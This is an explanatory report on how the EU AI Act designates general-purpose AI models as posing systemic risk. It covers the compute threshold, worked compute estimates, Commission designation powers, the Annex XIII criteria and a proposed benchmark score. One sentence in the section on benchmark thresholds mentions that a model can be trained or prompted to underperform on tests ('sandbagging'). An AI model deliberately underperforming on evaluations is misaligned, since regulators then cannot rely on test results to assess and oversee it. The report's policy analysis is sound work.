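# Non-compute criteria for designating general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk

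## How the compute threshold works and which models it leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These are the large models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that other companies build into their own products. Every provider of such a model has some basic duties, mainly to prepare technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Under the main test, the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate individual models on wider grounds, and the more models the threshold misses, the more it has to rely on this power.

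### Definitions and duties

Article 3(63) of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that set a rough threshold for generality of 10^23 FLOP of training compute, for models that generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might reach it. The threshold is only a guide, because a model below it may still be general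 enough to qualify and a model above it may be too narrow, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge noted in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The blog also noted that "significant generality" is undefined.

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to such capabilities, can spread at scale along the value chain and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must result from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

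The standard for capabilities is therefore relative. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, interpret it as covering the models at and above the frontier at any given time. A model that met the definition in 2023 may no longer meet it three years later, even if the model itself has not changed. The figure of 10^25, by contrast, stays the same until the Commission amends it.

Article 55 places four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A provider whose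 model crosses the compute threshold, or is going to, must also notify the Commission within two weeks.

### Estimating training compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running the model over a very large body of text. The text enters as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. For each token the computer first makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next. This costs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so that

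C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Meta's technical report. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only active parameters are used in the computation for a token, so N is the active number. The estimate is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about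 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. (Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.) Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, which took more compute to train, on most tasks.

The formula ignores some of the computation, notably the part that grows with the length of the text a model reads at once, but the omission matters little here. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the simple estimate for Llama 3.1 405B with a fuller calculation. The fuller calculation came to 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

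A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed actually reached, which in practice is between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of almost 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak, such a cluster passes 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days and reaches Llama's total in a little over two months. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues. Both example models differ from the threshold by more than that, so the choice of method doesn't change which side of it they fall on.

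There is less agreement on which compute to count. Under Recital 111, the total covers all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first run over general text, synthetic data is training material written by another model, and fine-tuning is shorter, later training on chosen examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training and because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Erben and colleagues would count every computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, but not the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, an exclusion they concede is hard to reconcile with the recital. None of these proposals would count a large model's training toward the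 total for a small model that learns from its output, even though the small model benefits from that training.

### The case for compute as a first screen

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the empirical finding that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, both because misuse becomes more dangerous and because more people come to rely on them. All three relationships are loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", with advantages that are mostly practical.

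A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its dataset, and has a strong commercial reason to do so when the run will cost millions. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, while training is under way. Calculating the number costs almost nothing. Outsiders can also check it, because the cloud companies that rent out the chips know how much their customers used without needing to see the model's design or data. Evasion is hard because, with a given set of methods, a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model. The threshold also spares small firms, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, counting only the chips for the final training run.

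They then rated eleven possible metrics on these features, in what they describe as a first pass. The table shows the ratings for the metrics closest to the Act's own criteria, along with two alternatives. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? | Outside verification |
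|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
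| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Compute scores highest in every column except the first, which matters most for catching the right models. Two of the Act's other criteria, parameters and data, largely repeat the information in compute, since their product determines it. Only data quality adds new information, and there is no standard way to measure it.

Erben and colleagues reach similar conclusions, though the two studies are not independent because Lennart Heim is an author of both. They consider a threshold in money workable but inferior. Computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the threshold would need constant revision, and it is unclear whether salaries and failed experiments should count towards it. Thresholds on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of ability, have the advantage of measuring capability directly. But scores change with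 the wording of a question, a developer can train or prompt a model to underperform (known as sandbagging), and nobody can test a model before it exists. These are fair objections to using benchmarks as the first filter, but they are much weaker against using them as a second filter, applied to finished models that have passed the compute filter.

Neither study proposes relying on compute alone. Heim and Koessler argue that it should trigger notification and further scrutiny, and that capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. The Act allows the compute-based classification to be corrected for models above and below the threshold. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue under Article 52(2) that it poses no systemic risk, and has an obvious interest in doing so. A provider whose model is below the threshold has an interest in avoiding designation, so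 the process has to be started by the Commission or by the scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the Commission.

### Models below the line

The most familiar gap comes from efficiency. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and DeepSeek-V3 is the standard example. The computer scientist Sara Hooker's central objection in her 2024 critique of compute thresholds was that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that the relation between size and performance is becoming harder to predict. Erben and colleagues agree, but they accept this gap because a regulator trying to capture every model above a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would also capture many old and harmless models. They would rather use compute to find the ten to twenty most advanced models and leave capable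 smaller ones to the Commission's power of designation under Article 51(1)(b). The gap is somewhat narrower because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models. Missing an efficient model therefore matters only while it is near the frontier, as DeepSeek-V3 was on its release, and not if it merely matches the leaders of two years ago. The Commission still has only a short time to act.

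The threshold can also miss models that acquire much of their ability after pre-training. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers, builds on DeepSeek-V3. By an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, this later training took about 20% of R1's compute. If the rest is the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for the base model, R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is less than half the threshold, despite a large gain in reasoning. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought it unlikely that improvements after pre-training would let models skip several generations of scaling, although they cited estimates that such techniques could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the original compute would. A year later Erben and colleagues wrote that they would probably not have foreseen the shift towards post-training. Compute that a model uses while answering does not count towards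 the threshold unless the developer also uses that process in training. A different company that does the extra training becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than one-third of the original model's compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Specialised scientific models need far less compute than general-purpose ones. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, generally take about a hundredth as much, and that their ability depends more on the quality of the data. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The AI Act has no equivalent. The Commission can also designate only general-purpose models, and its guidelines give weather modelling as an example of a task too narrow to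 qualify. A tool like AlphaFold 2 is therefore probably exempt from both the presumption and designation, however dangerous it is. Language models trained on biological data, such as the protein model ESM3, are harder to classify because they have a wider range of uses.

Finally, a model can matter because of how many people use it. GPT-3.5 powered the free version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 until 2024. Outside estimates put its training at a few times 10^24 FLOP, and more capable models existed well before 2024. An error or bias in such a model reaches millions of people, even though its abilities are unremarkable. Training compute doesn't measure this reach. Recital 111 treats a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach" as a ground separate from high capability. Heim and Koessler suggest considering the number of users alongside compute to catch the most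 widely used models, but point out that this number is hard to estimate before release. The number of users is also a poor guide to some dangers, such as the theft of a model that has no users yet.

### The threshold in 2026

The compute threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, shows it unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and no later change is known as of December 2026. That text includes the 2026 amendments to the Act made by the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Omnibus dealt with implementation problems such as missing technical standards.

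The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51(3) obliges it to do so by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself, when this is needed to reflect the state of the art. Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 in the same year, arguing that the existing threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The number is uncertain, with their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranging from 25 to 2,007 models. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory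 threshold a looming test*.

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk, but it could also leave out more models that do pose it. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover even Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,384 of the best chips available at the time.

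## The Commission's power to designate a model, and the seven criteria of Annex XIII

Under Article 51(1) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a), taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. The compute presumption applies to point (a), where it is used in place of a direct test of capability.

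Point (a) applies without a Commission decision. In principle it also covers models below 10^25 FLOP, because compute is only one way to establish high-impact capabilities. Had the rules applied in December 2024, DeepSeek would have had to notify the Commission of DeepSeek-V3 if the model matched the most advanced models of the day, even though its training took a third of the threshold compute. But Article 51 doesn't specify a benchmark or score. A provider below the threshold therefore can't tell exactly when the duty begins and has little reason to find out, so in practice such a model enters the category only if the Commission designates it.

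The Commission has two powers to designate a model. Article 52(1), on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, lets it designate a model with systemic risk that it should have been notified about. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page, this power is for models that already meet the requirements, where this was previously unknown or the provider failed to report it. Article 52(4) is wider and has to cover the gaps left by the compute threshold. It lets the Commission use the Annex XIII criteria to designate a model that does not meet Article 51(1)(a) but has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can also infer capability from indirect evidence, such as the training data, without a test showing that the model matches the frontier.

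### From alert to reassessment

The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(4) on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, which the European Commission says has 60 members. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, then informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and may use its investigative powers, which include demanding documents and testing the model.

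Articles 52(4) and 90 do not quite fit together. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 is a more obvious reason to designate it. Recital 113 describes the whole alert system as a way to bring possible candidates for classification to the AI Office's attention. The mismatch probably matters little, because the Commission can act on its own initiative after an alert of either kind. Timing was a greater constraint at first. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but Article 90 is in a later chapter that took effect only on 2 August 2026, so for a year the panel had no formal means of starting the process.

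Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to designate a model, even after an alert, or to decide by a certain date. The article also gives few procedural details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, but its listed subjects do not include designation. General EU law supplies some of the missing procedure. Under Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Commission must hear a company before taking an individual measure that would harm it, and must give reasons for the decision. The provider then normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

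Once designated, the model is subject to the four duties in Article 55 and joins a public list, which the Commission must keep up to date while protecting trade secrets. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, such as newer models having far surpassed the model or most of its users having left. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong therefore has to go to court. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reopen the case. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

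Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may attach to its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them under Article 52(3), and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines, states that the provider bears the burden of proof and that notification may be due before training is complete. The provider can therefore begin making its case before the model is on sale.

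Designation normally comes after a model's release, because research models fall outside the definition until they reach the market and there are no users to count before then. The Commission also bears the initial burden, and has to build its case largely from information the provider holds. The provider has none of the extra duties until the Commission finishes, so a slow investigation favours the provider. Under the compute presumption, by contrast, the model stays in the systemic-risk category while any dispute is settled.

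### The seven criteria

Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission "shall take into account" when deciding whether a model is equivalent. The table follows the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union (2024).

| Criterion | What it measures | Who holds the information | Number in the Annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | The provider; anyone, for an open-weight model | None |
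| (b) | Quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens | The provider | None |
| (c) | Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | The provider, and in part its cloud supplier | None (10^25 FLOP is in Article 51) |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Anyone with access to the model | None, though it refers to thresholds for each type |
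| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | The provider, and outside testers with access | None |
| (f) | Impact on the internal market due to reach | The provider, and companies that resell or host the model | 10,000 registered business users established in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | The same companies | None |

Only criterion (f) has a numerical threshold. A model that reaches it is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, but this is only one of the seven criteria and does not by itself place the model among those with systemic risk. The Annex gives the criteria no weights, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so a model can be unremarkable on most of them and still qualify. This gives the Commission a great deal of flexibility but makes its decisions hard for providers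 to predict.

The Commission can obtain evidence for some criteria more easily than for others. Under Annex XI of the Act, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model includes the number of parameters, types of input and output, number of data points, computational resources, training time and energy consumption, all of which bear on criteria (a) to (d). It does not include the number of users. Test results appear only in Annex XI's second section, which applies to providers of models that already have systemic risk. The Commission may therefore need a model's test results to decide whether to designate it, even though the routine duty to document them begins only after designation.

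Free and open-source models are even harder to assess. Their providers do not have to produce the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Outsiders can test an open-weight model and see its parameters and its types of input and output, but details of the training data may not be available. The developer also does not know how many people use the model, because anyone can download and run it. The Commission can request missing information, but it first needs a reason to look at the model.

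### How much parameters and data add to compute

Criteria (a), (b) and (c) overlap because training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × N × D), so any two of these quantities give the third. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens and one with 20 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens both use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Once the compute is known, the parameter and token counts show only how the developer divided it between a larger model and a longer training run. This division has some practical importance because the smaller model costs about a fifth as much to run per token and may spread more easily, but it is weak evidence that either model is more capable than its compute suggests.

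Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. The formula uses active parameters, whereas criterion (a) refers only to "the number of parameters of the model", and the Annex doesn't specify whether that means total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, more than Llama 3.1 405B, but only 37 billion are active, less than a tenth of Llama's count. The total does provide some separate information, because it indicates how much a model can store even if it uses only a little at a time. But a rule of thumb based on either count would mislead when applied to both mixture-of-experts and dense models.

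Data quality is the main independent information in these three criteria. A developer that filters its text well, or adds many worked solutions to difficult problems, can train a more capable model with the same compute. Quality also matters when a small model learns from the output of a large one, because the Commission could treat that output as unusually good data under criterion (b), even if the compute used to produce it doesn't count. There is no standard measure of quality, so the best evidence is likely to be the documentation, where providers have to describe where their data came from and how they selected and cleaned it.

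The other quantities in criterion (c), which are training cost, time and energy, can substitute for compute when the number of operations is unknown. Under Annex XIII, the Commission may use energy consumption as an indication of compute, but under Annex XI, a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption may estimate it from compute. An energy figure is therefore independent evidence of compute if it comes from an electricity bill, but not if the provider estimated it from compute.

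Compute is still useful below the threshold, because a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP is a more plausible candidate than one at 10^23. The Commission therefore need not treat 10^25 as a strict cutoff. But for a model well below the threshold, the figures for parameters, data size and compute will usually count against designation. To designate efficient or widely used models in this range, the Commission has to rely on data quality or on criteria (d) to (g). The drafters and the Commission seem to have recognised this. Recital 111 omits parameters and compute from its examples of the criteria, and the Commission's own examples are capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

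### What the other four criteria add

Criterion (d) allows for differences between kinds of model that a single compute threshold does not reflect. Image generators, for example, typically need much less compute than the largest language models, so a leading one can be far below 10^25 FLOP. The Annex refers to "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each modality (type of input or output), which would allow the Commission to compare an image model with other image models. But the Act does not set these thresholds, and Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models regardless of modality. The Annex's only reference to scientific models is its mention of biological sequences, which is relevant only if the model is general-purpose.

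Criterion (e) concerns capability. Besides benchmarks and other evaluations, it covers the number of tasks a model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools available to it. This is the criterion that should identify an efficient model, since it depends on performance and not on how the developer achieved it. It is also the least settled, because the Annex does not define autonomy or scalability, or specify how to combine the different results. Access to tools depends partly on the product built around a model. The same model may run code and browse the web in one product and only produce text in another, and a developer can add tools after release without any training.

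Criteria (f) and (g) concern reach rather than ability. Criterion (f) counts registered business users established in the EU, while (g) counts registered end-users, with no geographical limit or numerical threshold. The word "registered" is awkward in both because people can use a model through another company's product without registering with the model's developer. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied reach for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. However the Commission counts users, two models with the same training compute can have very different totals, so no figure from training can replace a user count.

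### Does the Commission also have to show systemic risk?

Article 51 refers to capabilities and impact, while Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. The Act does not explain how the two provisions relate. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient. Otherwise, they argue, all of the most advanced models would be classified as posing systemic risk, even one with near-perfect safeguards that posed no real systemic risk. They would also require a model to meet every element of the definition in Article 3(65). Their argument concerns Article 51(1) as a whole, so if it is right, the Commission has to prove both high-impact capabilities and every element of that definition when it designates a model.

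Article 52 also supports their view. Under Article 52(2), a model can meet the capability condition and still pose no systemic risk, so the two cannot be the same. Article 52(4) is about designating a model "as presenting systemic risks", and the only alerts it mentions are about a concrete risk. There is also a fairness argument, because the right to rebut in Article 52(2) covers only models that meet point (a), not models that the Commission designates as equivalent. If the Commission could disregard the actual risk, the provider of an equivalent model would have a weaker defence than the provider of a much larger one.

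The opposite reading is that the seven criteria are the test for systemic risk, with no further test after them. The plain wording of Article 51(1) supports it, because a model must be classified if "any" of the conditions applies, and point (b) requires only equivalence with point (a). Article 52(4) makes the Annex XIII criteria the basis for designation, and reassessment again considers whether the model poses systemic risks on the basis of those criteria. The word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) also fits this reading, since it treats the absence of risk as a defence for the provider to prove.

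The plain wording is the stronger argument about what the Commission has to prove, but the fairness argument still makes it unwise to ignore evidence of low risk that a provider offers at the hearing. The choice between the two arguments will make little difference for most models, because showing that a model is as good as the most advanced models at, say, planning cyberattacks already provides most of the evidence needed to show a systemic risk. It could matter for a highly capable model that only a few vetted customers can use.

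### Is impact enough without frontier capabilities?

A more consequential dispute is whether the Commission can designate models like GPT-3.5 in 2024, which had an enormous number of users but abilities well behind the frontier. Point (b) requires "capabilities or an impact" at an equivalent level, which most naturally means that impact alone is enough. If a model also needed frontier capabilities, the words about impact would be unnecessary, because it would already qualify on its capabilities. Two of the seven criteria measure only reach. Recital 111 also treats a significant impact on the internal market as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission describes designation as a way to capture models "with an impact equivalent to the most advanced models".

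The case against designating a popular but dated model starts from Article 3(65), under which a systemic risk has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A dated model has no such capabilities, because it no longer matches the frontier. Recital 111 itself assumes that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and a recital cannot override an article in any case. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. On this view, evidence of reach under criteria (f) and (g) can be decisive for a model close to the frontier, but cannot justify designating one that is far behind.

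Much therefore depends on "specific to", for which Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings:

- The whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude many serious risks, because older models pose them too.
- The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models, for example because they give much more help to someone planning a biological attack.
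- The risk comes from capabilities that the most advanced models have but do not have exclusively, such as producing text or images.

A widely used older model could qualify only under the last meaning. It may mislead or discriminate against millions of people, but this is because millions use it, and a more advanced model with the same users might cause no more harm. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this broader meaning as policy, but they conclude that the meaning based on the level of risk is correct as the law stands. One reason is that Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which makes little sense if ordinary text generation counts. They regard the result as a mistake in the Act. Their examples of serious harm include sexualised fake images of real people, made with image models that were not at the frontier. They also object that a model can lose its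 classification when a better one appears, even if its own risks and uses have not changed.

The comparison is also difficult because point (b) refers to an impact equivalent to "those set out in point (a)", but point (a) sets out only capabilities. Recital 111 instead uses the impact of models "captured by the set threshold" as the standard. That is easier to apply, but models above 10^25 FLOP include both the most popular chatbots and models with few users, so the Commission would have to choose which of them to compare against.

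It is also unclear what kind of impact counts. Article 3(65) refers to impact on the Union market, which could mean only economic effects. Hacker and colleagues argue that the market includes fundamental rights, because EU law builds them into market rules and the definition itself mentions them. On that reading, large-scale discrimination would count even if its economic effects were hard to trace. Criterion (f) avoids the question by presuming impact once a model is available to a set number of business users.

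On balance, impact alone should be enough for designation. Article 51(1)(b) is the specific rule for these decisions, and requiring frontier capabilities under both halves of it would make the words "or an impact" almost redundant. But a court might well disagree. EU judges generally allow the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, but they decide for themselves what a definition means, because that is a question of law. The safest first case would be a model with wide reach and abilities close to the frontier. The Commission would take a much greater legal risk by designating a model that was merely popular, which is also the kind that the compute threshold is least able to detect.

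### Changing the criteria

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to amend Annex XIII by delegated act, "by specifying and updating the criteria". The Commission could use this power to specify a number of end-users in criterion (g), set thresholds for each modality or settle whether criterion (a) means total or active parameters. It is less clear whether the Commission could delete or add criteria. Delegated acts may change only the non-essential elements of a law, so the Commission could not use one to rewrite the definition of systemic risk or the condition in Article 51(1)(b). The dispute over impact is therefore for the courts or the legislature to resolve.

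The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, keep some control over the Commission's power to amend the Annex. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects. Either can revoke it at any time. Unless both approve an amendment early, it takes effect only after three months in which neither has objected, and they can extend that period by another three months.

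The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restated these rules on delegated acts in July 2026. It made many other changes to the Act but did not change Articles 51, 52 and 90 or Annex XIII. The Commission does not appear to have amended Annex XIII by delegated act either.

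## A benchmark score for high-impact capabilities

The AI Act mentions benchmarks in both Article 51 and Annex XIII, but it does not name one or set a passing score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest how the Commission could do both. Their method combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), but it does not represent the Commission's position. They leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

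### From four benchmarks to one number

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so one number can summarise several results. Hobbhahn and colleagues calculate this number using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique. Suppose each model is a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark. If strong models do better on everything, the points form a long, thin cloud that runs from the weakest models to the strongest. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component, and a model's score is its position along that direction. Further components capture the remaining differences between models.

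The data come from 33 models and four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search.
- MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a widely used set of competition mathematics.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

The first component explains 69% of the variation in results, the second 18% and the third 6%. If the four benchmarks measured unrelated skills, each component would explain about 25%. The benchmarks therefore share a strong common factor, which Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret as general capability. But this factor leaves almost a third of the variation unexplained. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same overall score, although DeepSeek-V3 is almost ten percentage points better at mathematics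 and Sonnet is more than five points better at programming.

Before running the PCA, the researchers standardise each benchmark, so that one with widely spread results does not dominate. The score is then

Score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and the spread of all the models' results on it, and wᵢ is the weight from the PCA. Since only xᵢ changes from model to model, the formula simplifies to

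Score = 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

with each result written as a fraction, so that 76.3% is 0.763. A score of zero is the average for the 33 models. GPQA-Diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because results on it vary least. After standardising, the four weights are almost equal, at between 23% and 26% of the total.

The reference model is GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, which scores 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues picked it arbitrarily as an illustration and would leave the actual choice to the regulator. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach that score. The table shows the study's results for six models.

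| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

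### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

For DeepSeek-V3, whose training took about a third of the threshold compute, the formula gives

3.27 × 0.551 + 2.60 × 0.763 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

For Llama 3.1 405B, at nearly four times the threshold, it gives

3.27 × 0.359 + 2.60 × 0.732 + 2.30 × 0.452 + 1.98 × 0.829 − 5.25 ≈ 0.51

(The study's own figures are slightly higher because it used unrounded multipliers.) The score therefore reverses the result of the compute presumption for both models. Their scores differ by 1.30, and about 85% of that gap comes from GPQA-Diamond and MATH-level-5. The two models are much closer on broad knowledge and short programming tasks.

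The score would also catch Qwen2.5-72B, which is efficient like DeepSeek-V3. This open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba scores 1.11. Alibaba reported training it on about 18 trillion tokens, which puts its compute at roughly 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, also below the threshold.

Llama's low score would not remove it from the systemic-risk category, because the compute presumption applies regardless of benchmark results. But Meta could cite the score to argue under Article 52(2) that the model poses no systemic risk. An official benchmark score would therefore help providers get large, mediocre models out of the category and help the Commission bring small, capable ones in.

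Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version for a regulator that wants a wider audience to follow the calculation. It takes the unweighted average of the benchmark scores. DeepSeek-V3 averages 71.5%, GPT-4o 63.8% and Llama 59.3%, and the same nine models reach the threshold. The PCA therefore makes almost no difference to the outcome in this example. It is mainly useful as evidence that a single average is reasonable.

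### The three-step test

To save weaker models from a full set of tests, the study proposes doing them in stages, with cut-offs that are again only illustrative:

1. Run the model on MMLU-Pro. Below 65%, it does not have high-impact capabilities and testing stops.
2. Run it on GPQA-Diamond and MATH-level-5. Testing stops if it scores below 40% and 45% respectively.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the overall score.

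DeepSeek-V3 passes the first two steps easily. Llama 3.1 405B passes the first with 73.2% but fails the second because it scores 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 40% cut-off, although its 45.2% on MATH-level-5 is just high enough. The wording of step two leaves some doubt about whether a model fails if it misses one cut-off or only if it misses both. Llama would fail the test either way, because its score of 0.51 is too low to pass step three.

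The first step removes 19 of the 33 models and the second removes another three, if missing one cut-off is enough to rule a model out. None of those 22 models scores higher overall than GPT-4o, so the shortcut saves a lot of testing without changing any results.

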